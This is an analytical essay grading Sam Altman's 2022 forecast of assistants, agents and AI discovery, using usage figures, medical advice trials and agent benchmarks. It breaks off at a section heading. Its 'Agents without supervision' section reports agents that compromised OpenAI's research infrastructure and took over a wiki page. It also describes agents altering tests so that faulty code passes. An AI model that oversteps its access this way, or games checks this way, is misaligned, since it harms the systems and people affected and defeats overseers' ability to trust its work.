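# Sam Altman's 2022 ChatGPT launch thread: assistants, then agents, then AI that discovers knowledge

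## What did Altman predict, and how can it be graded?

ChatGPT is a computer program that answers questions and follows instructions typed in ordinary language. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the release that day in a short thread on Twitter (now X). He predicted that people would soon have helpful assistants, later systems that do tasks for them, and eventually systems that discover new knowledge. People would use all three by talking to them.

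ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. This training lets it answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI had sold programmers access to one such model, GPT-3, since 2020. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), the transcript of a talk at the venture capital firm's conference, Altman recalled that most of the world had barely noticed GPT-3.

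### The thread

The first post announced the launch and gave a web address. On ChatGPT's third anniversary, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the announcement "low key", which is consistent with the first post.

Altman then wrote that language interfaces "are going to be a big deal". A language interface lets people use a computer by saying or writing what they want in ordinary language, without menus or code. Users would talk to the computer and get what they asked for, "for increasingly complex definitions of 'want'". That phrase summarizes the rest of the forecast, in which requests grow from answers to finished jobs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) quoted these lines on launch day, along with his warning that ChatGPT was an early demo with "a lot of limitations" and "very much a research release".

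After the warning, Altman described three stages. "Soon" there would be helpful assistants that talk with people, answer their questions and give advice. "Later" a user could have something that "goes off" and does tasks, and "eventually" something that goes off and discovers new knowledge. Systems in the middle stage are now usually called agents. An agent works through the many steps of a task using tools, such as a browser or a code editor, while an assistant leaves the user to act. New knowledge has to mean a true result that no person had found before, since an assistant can already retrieve known results from the literature.

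Altman closed by returning to language interfaces, saying the same interface would work for all three stages. He said science fiction had got this right, and that language was "probably the next best thing" until neural interfaces (direct links between brain and computer) arrive. He hedged both of his remarks about interfaces, with "I think" and "probably", but did not hedge the three stages.

Altman had made most of these predictions before. In April 2022, when OpenAI showed its image generator DALL·E 2, he wrote on his blog about a coming "computer interface trend" in which people say what they want and the computer does it. He also imagined an "AI office worker" that takes requests as a human does. The ChatGPT thread added a later stage in which AI discovers new knowledge.

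Some accounts of the thread date it to December. Twitter shows post times in each reader's own time zone, so a thread posted on the afternoon of 30 November in the United States is dated 1 December for readers in East Asia.

### What OpenAI thought it was releasing

At launch, ChatGPT was a web page with a text box. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people grade a model's outputs, and further training makes outputs like the highly graded ones more likely. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and turn down some improper requests, but it could not open a website or run a program, so it was not an agent. OpenAI admitted that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. OpenAI added in its launch post that the model usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request when it should have asked.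 Altman soon called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and told people not to rely on it for anything important, in posts that VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks* reported.

OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes in an interview that Willison quotes. According to Forbes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, then resumed work on it in November after those tools failed to catch on internally. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

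Altman later gave a slightly different account. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital, he said that customers had built few good businesses on GPT-3 but loved chatting with it on OpenAI's test page, although it was terrible at chat, and that the company had become strongly convinced that people "just want to talk to the model". Both accounts can be true, since a company may believe in talking computers and still think poorly of the one it has. But the bets are better evidence of what OpenAI's staff foresaw, because they were made before ChatGPT had any users, while Altman gave his account after it had hundreds of millions. Altman has also written that the success came "to our surprise".

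### What the forecast leaves out

Forecasters usually grade one another on a stated event, a date and a probability. Under the common Brier rule, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. Altman gave no probabilities, so his predictions cannot be scored this way. He also gave no dates. His words "soon", "later" and "eventually" put the predictions in order but set no deadlines, so no one can mark the "eventually" prediction wrong for being late.

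The missing thresholds matter at least as much. Altman didn't specify how good the advice must be before an assistant counts as helpful, whether an agent has gone off and done a task if a person had to correct it nine times along the way, or who made the discovery when a mathematician and a model find a proof together.

A numerical score is therefore out of reach, but four plainer questions still apply to each stage.

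1. Arrival: does the thing exist, and can people use it?
2. Order: did it come in the place Altman gave it?
3. Wording: does it do what the words say?
4. Foresight: was this hard to see coming in late 2022?

Arrival is the easiest test to pass, because almost any product with the right label meets it. The wording test is stricter, and for agents it depends largely on interventions, which are moments when a person corrects or redirects the system before it finishes its task.

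The order of Altman's predictions matters because people had been wrong about the order of AI's abilities before. In his DALL·E 2 post, Altman recalled that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would take over physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps creative work last. By 2022, it seemed to him to be happening in the opposite order.

Altman's foresight needs the most care to grade because he ran the company that was going to build these systems. His forecast was partly a statement of plans, and he had far more influence over whether it came true than an outside forecaster would.

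### Dates from Altman's other statements

Altman has given dates for the same ideas on other occasions. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), published twenty months before the thread, he predicted that within five years programs that can think would "read legal documents and give medical advice". Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions. He expected new scientific discoveries in "the decades after that". On this timetable, the thread's "soon" runs to March 2026 and its "eventually" begins in the 2030s.

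In July 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a five-level scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. The scale includes the thread's three stages in the same order and adds human-level problem-solving between the first two. OpenAI put itself on the first level and close to the second. PYMNTS reported that the scale defined agents as systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, a threshold the thread lacked. Axios was unimpressed by the scale and suggested that AI companies might be moving their hand-waving "from one set of words to another".

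Altman gave a much nearer date in January 2025, when he wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI had a product almost ready to ship when he made this forecast. Later that month it released Operator, which works a web browser for its user. At the launch, Altman said of agents, "You give them a task and they go off and do it." This is very close to his 2022 wording, so there is little doubt about what he meant by the second stage.

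At the Sequoia talk in May, Altman said he expected 2025 to be a year of agents doing work, above all coding, and 2026 a year of "AIs discovering new stuff", with useful robots in 2027. He called this a guess off the top of his head. A month later, he repeated the sequence in "The Gentle Singularity", but treated agents as having already arrived. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights.

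OpenAI's most precise targets come from a livestream in October 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman said at the time that the company might fail completely. OpenAI has since declared the first target met, by its own measurements, in *Research acceleration* (2026). Asked on the livestream when AGI would come, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather define an automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025).

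The last stage gets very different grades on these two scales. A machine that discovers things in 2026 is years early if Altman still held to his 2021 timetable in November 2022, but on time if he already had something like his 2025 dates in mind. The thread doesn't show which timetable he meant. The later dates reflect what he came to expect after seeing more capable systems, so it would be too generous to read them back into the word "eventually".

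Altman's statements also differ on who makes the discoveries. In the thread, the AI goes off and finds new knowledge itself. In the Sequoia talk, AIs might make very large discoveries "or assist humans in doing that". Axios lists OpenAI's fourth level as AI that "can aid in invention", while PYMNTS summarizes it as AI that can develop innovations. Altman's description of agents softened in a similar way. Neowin's *Sam Altman says AI could soon help with discovering new knowledge* (2025) reports that at another conference that year he likened them to junior employees, whose human colleagues assign their work, check its quality and give feedback. Such an agent would be useful, but it is less independent than the one described in the thread. Where the versions differ, the prediction should be graded on its 2022 wording.

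### What the sceptics expected

How hard the forecast was to make depends on what other informed people expected at the time, and some expected the opposite. In December 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) wrote in *gpt-4 prediction* that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would not be very useful or see much practical use. nostalgebraist expected businesses to use it as they used GPT-3, mostly for advertising copy and some help with code.

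Nostalgebraist's argument directly contradicted Altman's claim about language interfaces, and it applied even if the model was capable. OpenAI, nostalgebraist wrote, was a superb research laboratory that sold its research more or less raw and left customers to find a use for it, which nobody knew how to do. Nostalgebraist compared this to discovering nuclear fission and selling it through a panel of thousands of mysterious knobs. Chat did not solve the problem, on this account, because human graders had rewarded the model for sounding like an imagined super-intelligent Siri. If a user asked what it could do, it made up an answer to suit that character. An office worker with an ordinary task would try it, find that it did not work in any familiar sense, and use something else.

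nostalgebraist's prediction was also easier to check than anything in the thread. It was meant to hold for at least a year after GPT-4 went on sale, and it would be false in spirit if price alone prevented transformative uses. OpenAI was projecting dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024, and nostalgebraist wrote that either the projection or the prediction would come true, but not both. In the same post, nostalgebraist warned anyone grading forecasts that if enough people guess, someone will be right by luck and look wise afterwards.

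Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, guaranteed in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* (2022) that GPT-4 would blow minds, then listed seven things that would still be wrong with it. Two of them bear on Altman's thread. GPT-4 would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice, and people building virtual assistants would find that they could not reliably match a user's words to the user's intentions. Marcus apparently thought the list still held when he reprinted nearly all of it for the next model in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. Henley objected to the chat interface itself in *Natural language is the lazy user interface* (January 2023), because it leaves the user to work out what to ask, when and how, and then to make sense of the reply.

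Three essays are too few to represent general opinion, and two of them discuss only GPT-4. Both could be right about that model and Altman's undated "soon" could still prove correct. But all three authors mainly disputed the nearest and most modest part of his forecast, which now seems the hardest to doubt: that people would get useful help from a computer by talking to it.

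## Did helpful assistants arrive soon, and did people take to talking to computers?

The nearest-term part of Altman's forecast was already partly true when he posted it, because ChatGPT could talk with people and answer their questions. It was not yet clear whether ChatGPT and its successors would be helpful, especially when giving advice, or whether many people would want to use a computer by talking to it.

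### How many people use ChatGPT

A million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days, and its audience kept growing. It had 700 million weekly users by July 2025 and 900 million by late February 2026. OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users at the end of July, later than it had first expected, CTV News reported. By the company's developer conference in September, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

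These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include people who ask only one question in a week. But the average user sent roughly 26 messages a week in July 2025, based on the total of about 18 billion that Search Engine Journal reported. DoNews, a Chinese news site relaying a Bloomberg report, put the number of paying users at more than 100 million in December 2026, or about one in twelve.

This is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's prediction that GPT-4 would see little practical use. Many people probably gave up on it, but hundreds of millions found some use for it.

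### What people ask for

The most detailed account of that use is a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. They sorted messages with automated tools so that no researcher had to read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while Search Engine Journal describes a representative sample of about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025.

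The economists divided messages by what the user wanted. In 49% of messages, users were "asking" for information or clarification. In 40%, they were "doing", which means they wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In the remaining 11%, they were "expressing" views or feelings without wanting information or action. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. Over a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

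The label "Doing" is misleading here because it sounds like Altman's second stage, agents. In most of these cases, the program writes something that the user then uses, such as an email draft or a piece of code, so it is still an assistant.

Questions made up a growing share of messages in 2025. The Independent reported from the same study that "asking" had risen to just over half of messages, while "doing" had fallen to 35%, more than a tenth lower than a year before. Its figures were probably for the latest month, whereas OpenAI gave an average for the whole period.

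In August 2026 OpenAI announced a move in the opposite direction in *From asking to doing* (2026). Its main evidence was that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere. This compares two settings and does not establish a change over time. Outside work, "asking" is still the largest category. However, the data would miss much of any real shift towards agents, because they leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Messages about images and other media changed more clearly in the 2026 figures, growing to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image generator in April.

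### Is the advice any good?

Altman said that assistants would "give advice", and people do ask for it. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to recommend how urgently a user should see a clinician, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

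Medicine is a good place to test whether the advice helps, because doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand. In a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home, name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a web search.

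When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, who didn't use them. The models were much less accurate at choosing what to do. On their own they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group. So bad communication explains most of the failure to name the condition, but the models themselves account for much of the failure to choose the right action.

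Communication broke down on both sides. Participants often left out important details because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models' answers changed dramatically with small changes in wording, such as whether a headache had come on "suddenly". According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the models also often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell them apart. Medical exams hide these problems because the questions come with the relevant facts already picked out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague worry and a description that a doctor could use the "preformulation gap". Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which failed to predict the trouble that real people had.

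This result favours two of the sceptics: Marcus, who doubted GPT-4's medical advice, and Henley, who thought chat left too much of the work to the user. But *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* covers three old models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The participants were also acting out a written case, while someone with a real headache can answer questions about it that the script leaves out.

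Two later trials at Google used people with real health concerns. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One version only responded to what the user brought up, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before listing possible diagnoses, either by working through the questions doctors learn to ask or by choosing their own. These four were on average 27.57% more accurate than the plain chatbot. A list counted as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the participant had received from a clinician. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used the doctors' questions and versions that chose their own.

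In 517 of these cases, doctors also read the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses, which were less accurate than the chatbot's. But the doctors were at a disadvantage because they could neither examine the patients nor ask them anything. Breda and colleagues also graded the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded after talking to it, which is what Bean and colleagues graded in the Oxford trial. Interviewing users therefore deals with the details they leave out, but the SymptomAI results don't establish whether users would pick the right diagnosis from a list of five.

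In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as a way to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used either a plain chatbot or a structured one that asked about their situation, told them what to expect and helped them draw up questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also found the structured version more thorough. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better than using none.

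Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the users' own. This makes popularity a weak guide to the quality of advice, even outside their trial. People may return to ChatGPT every day because it makes them feel well informed, and the usage figures would look the same if some of its advice were poor.

The newest model in these trials is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and late-2026 models may well do better. The evidence still supports a qualified yes on the wording test. Assistants give advice that is often good, but how much it helps depends heavily on how the conversation goes.

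### Being right every time

An adviser also needs to be consistent. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it four questions has about a one in nine chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Most benchmarks score single attempts, which makes this easy to overlook.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to expose the problem. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and on repeated tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under the stricter rule. Some smaller, faster models fell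 much further, one to 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one recent model had got wrong, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions. Also, 73% of the remaining errors were in reading images, which matters less to someone asking about a tenancy agreement. Still, the Oxford participants ran into this weakness when a changed word produced different advice, and the best models of late 2026 have reduced it but not eliminated it.

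### One interface for everything

Altman also claimed that the same language interface would work for assistants, agents and systems that discover new knowledge. It does work for making requests, since a user can type into the same kind of text box to ask about a sore knee, have a physiotherapist booked or request a proof of a conjecture. In September 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "shared surface" on which people and agents can work together.

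Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, argued in 2023 that AI had brought a large change in how people use computers. For decades, they had given one command after another and checked each result. With AI, he argued, they state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the machine. This is close to what Altman meant by getting what you ask for. Nielsen also saw a drawback, because people who don't know how the computer produced a result may find it hard to spot or correct mistakes.

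People do most of this talking by typing. ChatGPT's voice features have 250 million weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. That is about a fifth of all users, and it includes people who only dictate text. Speech has become more natural, however, with models that users can interrupt and that make the small noises of a person listening. In September 2026 OpenAI also added voice to ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, so users can ask aloud for a presentation or a spreadsheet, according to The News International's *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026). This is close to the science fiction that Altman had in mind. He also expected neural interfaces to work better than language one day, but so far they have mainly served people with paralysis in medical trials.

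Language works less well for inspecting and steering long work. Chat messages scroll out of view, and nobody can judge an agent's changes to forty files from its messages alone. Small corrections are also awkward, since clicking on a sentence is quicker than describing where it is. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of chat for editing when it introduced canvas in October 2024, a panel beside the conversation where the user and the model work on the same document. Anthropic had given its Claude models a similar panel that June. Mathematicians can pose a problem in English, but they increasingly rely on formal languages such as Lean because a computer can check a proof only if a person or a model writes it in one. People can therefore start all three kinds of work in ordinary language, but they need other tools to judge the results.

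The medical trials suggest that chatbots needed to take more of a lead in conversations. In Tan and colleagues' study, every version of the chatbot used the same model and screen, but people felt better prepared when its hidden instructions made it lead the conversation. Henley's objection is much weaker against a chatbot that asks good questions than against one that guesses what its users mean, as ChatGPT did at launch.

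## Can AI now go off and do tasks?

In the second stage of Altman's forecast, AI agents do tasks for people. An agent would rebook a flight, for example, where an assistant would only explain how. Companies now sell these agents, and tens of millions of people use them every week. How independently they can work is less clear, because people still have to correct and redirect them, especially on long tasks.

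### Agents before and after the thread

Researchers were already building agents when Altman posted his thread. In December 2021 OpenAI had presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that typed searches, followed links and collected quotations before it answered a question. In September 2022 the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that used a web browser and could, for example, search a property site for a house that matched a typed description. A month later, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model writes out a thought, takes an action such as a Wikipedia search, and reads the result before its next thought. Most agents still work in a loop like this. Altman therefore deserves only modest credit for foreseeing that people would build agents, though it was much harder to know whether agents would work outside a demonstration.

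At first, AI agents mostly failed to complete tasks on their own. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's new GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the model split it into smaller tasks, tried one, saved the result and chose the next. It became very popular with programmers within weeks, but it often repeated the same search or lost track of what it had already done. One reason for the failures is that errors compound over many steps. If each step has a 95% chance of going right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 mainly to write good replies, so it had little training in detecting and recovering from failed steps.

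### Operator: an agent in a web browser

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Altman introduced it in almost the same words he had used in his 2022 thread. It came just over two years after ChatGPT, so agents followed assistants, in the order he had given. But Anthropic had released a demonstration the previous October, and Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, thought Operator looked very similar to it.

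OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains how Operator worked. The user typed a task, such as ordering groceries, and Operator opened a browser on a remote computer and took a screenshot. Its model reasoned in writing about what the screen showed and what to do next, then chose a click, a scroll or some keystrokes. Operator then took another screenshot to see what had changed, and repeated these steps until it judged the task complete or needed the user. Because it worked from screenshots, it could use websites designed for people without any special connection to them.

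Users still had to stay near the screen, though. Operator had them take control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. It asked for approval before it placed an order or sent an email, and on email and financial sites the user had to watch it work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). It declined to make bank transfers. Most of these stops were approvals rather than interventions, because the user wasn't correcting anything. They were sensible, since nobody can take back a sent email.

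Operator also made plenty of mistakes. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks across a whole computer, its model completed 38.1% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses working copies of shops, forums and other sites, it scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. On WebVoyager, where most tasks are fairly simple, it scored 87%. Earlier agents built only for web browsing had already scored 57.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager, so Operator's main advance was in using a computer more generally.

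OpenAI also published results for a handful of tasks that it had run ten times each. Operator entered a grocery list in a to-do app correctly every time, but it found a suitable house in Seattle only three times, a task close to what Adept had demonstrated more than two years earlier. It found a concert hall for hire in London eight times when the request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, and three times when it did not. The more detailed request left part of the agent's work to the user, who had to know about the filters.

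Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that all the tasks in the launch demonstrations were already easy to do without an agent. In July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent", which users could select from a menu in the ordinary text box.

### Codex: an agent for code

Programmers soon got an agent that they could leave alone for longer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a limited version of Codex that programmers ran from a command line, and in May it added a version that ran on OpenAI's computers. The user describes a bug to fix or a feature to add. Codex gets an isolated copy of the project's code, reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it can edit the code and try again. It then produces a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer can review and accept or reject.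 Codex works for up to 30 minutes on a single task, according to *OpenAI Codex Team*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two of the people behind it.

This suits an unattended agent much better than shopping does. Codex can detect a problem from a failed test before anyone has looked at its work. Its mistakes stay in the copy until someone accepts the changes, so it needs approval only once, at the end, whereas Operator had to stop for approval along the way. In May 2025, "goes off and does tasks" was already a fair description of an agent that fixed small bugs, but it overstated how independently an agent could buy groceries.

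### How many people use agents

Codex had a small audience for most of its first year. In early March 2026 it had 1.6 million weekly users, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). By June it had more than 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% of them were "knowledge workers", who mostly wanted reports, spreadsheets and presentations.

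In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Less than two weeks later, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had 10 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The figure had passed 35 million by the company's developer conference in late September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). That is about 2.9% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

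Some of this growth probably came from convenience. OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop program on the day it launched ChatGPT Work, according to 董's article for a Chinese financial site, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Many people may have tried an agent because it appeared in a program they already used.

The 3% share is also rough because the products overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in one week of June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex and 21.9% of those in ChatGPT used an outside tool. So people sometimes just chat with Codex, and ordinary ChatGPT sometimes searches the web or runs code. The researchers all worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors, but they had usage data that nobody outside the company could have collected.

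Johnston and colleagues found that Codex was used much more at work than at home. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used it in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with company accounts. But the people who used it used it heavily, and Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens (small pieces of text) that company accounts got from the two products. At OpenAI itself, the share was 99.8%. OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other offices, since they have unlimited use and the company ran training sessions to get them started. Still, people outside OpenAI could use Codex too, and most of them used it far less. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on how a workplace organises and reviews its work as well as on what the model can do.

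People have also begun to ask agents to do much larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted that a model estimated these times from a 0.1% sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The larger problem is that the estimates cover requests rather than completed work, so a request for a complete accounting system counts as more than eight hours even if the agent fails to build one that works.

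Most users also didn't hand over a task and leave. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, which suggests that people start with the main job and then ask for smaller changes. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two Codex tasks running at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues studied. At OpenAI, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point.

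### How much help agents need

OpenAI's own researchers give the best view of what agents can do with expert users and plenty of computing power. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met its research intern target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself. The definition is also a lower bar than the one in the thread, because a system that works under human direction isn't quite going off to do tasks on its own.

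Most news reports picked up the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated it by adding up the time its agents spent running and dividing it into eight-hour days. At that rate, a hundred researchers working a normal day would have agents running for a total of 2,480 hours. The figure measures only running time, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a useful experiment. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

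The intervention figures are more informative. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering", and that they need more of it as tasks get harder. The figures cover only successful tasks, so they leave out those that failed despite human help. OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

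Three weeks later, OpenAI described the same abilities more favourably. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, told its developer conference that its models could now finish over a third of day-long research tasks unaided (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The two statements can both be true. If fewer than half of agents' successes are unaided, agents would have to succeed at more than two-thirds of all tasks to finish a third of them unaided. That is plausible, although the two figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of task. By OpenAI's figure, a researcher who leaves for the day may come back to unfinished or incorrect work in nearly two out of three cases.

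Agents also do little to decide what to work on. Very little of what OpenAI's research agents wrote was high-level planning, and much of the rest was code, technical help and experiment monitoring. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* called the intern a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers, which seems about right. This does not count heavily against Altman, because his second stage was about AI doing tasks that people chose.

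### Tests outside OpenAI

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an agent's chance of finishing it falls to 50%. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. By February 2026 METR put the best one at roughly 14 hours, with a very wide margin of error because its test set contained few tasks that long. This is very fast progress, but a 50% chance is a low standard for work that nobody intends to check. When METR required 80% reliability in 2025, the one-hour horizon fell to about 15 minutes.

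AI can finish a task without saving anyone time. In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a real speed-up, but METR considered the result unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. The tools in the original study are now far out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution about OpenAI's remark that many of its staff feel agents are speeding up their research.

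The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents can complete whole freelance jobs, such as designing a product or editing a video. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept in 2.5% of projects. That score is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but it helps in judging Altman's January 2025 forecast that agents would join the workforce that year. His forecast was defensible for programming but too early for freelance work in general.

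### Agents without supervision

OpenAI now sells agents that come closer to Altman's wording than Operator or the first Codex did. At the September conference it introduced "dots", which run all the time on their own cloud computers. OpenAI says they can take on "ongoing responsibilities". Altman told the audience, "I have been waiting for this product for years." How such an agent handles obstacles matters more when users watch it less.

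OpenAI's agents have acted more independently than the company wanted. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had failed to disclose it.

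An agent can also appear to finish a task by cheating, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Even rare cheating adds up when agents work unsupervised. If an agent cheated on 1% of its tasks, someone who gave it five tasks every working day would get about one dishonest result a month.

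## Has AI discovered new knowledge?

The last stage of Altman's forecast, in which AI discovers new knowledge, arrived in 2026, when AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The claims of 2023–2025 were much smaller, and specialists severely criticized some of them. AI has also made discoveries in the laboratory sciences, but more slowly, because someone has to test each idea by experiment.

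### Discoveries before the thread

Specialised AI systems were making discoveries before Altman posted his thread, which complicates his sequence of assistants, then agents, then discovery. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a neural network to pick out halicin, a compound once studied for diabetes, as a possible antibiotic, then confirmed in mice that it worked.

DeepMind published AlphaTensor on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before the thread. AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind set up the search as a game in which methods with fewer multiplications scored higher. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

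Altman had a single language interface in mind, so his forecast is best read as being about a general system that a user asks in words. Nobody could ask AlphaTensor a question, and its makers had to turn one problem into a game and train a system to play it. On this reading, AlphaTensor and the MIT network don't count, and the stages came in the order he predicted. They put the third stage before the first only if the forecast is taken literally.

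### Language models with an automatic scorer

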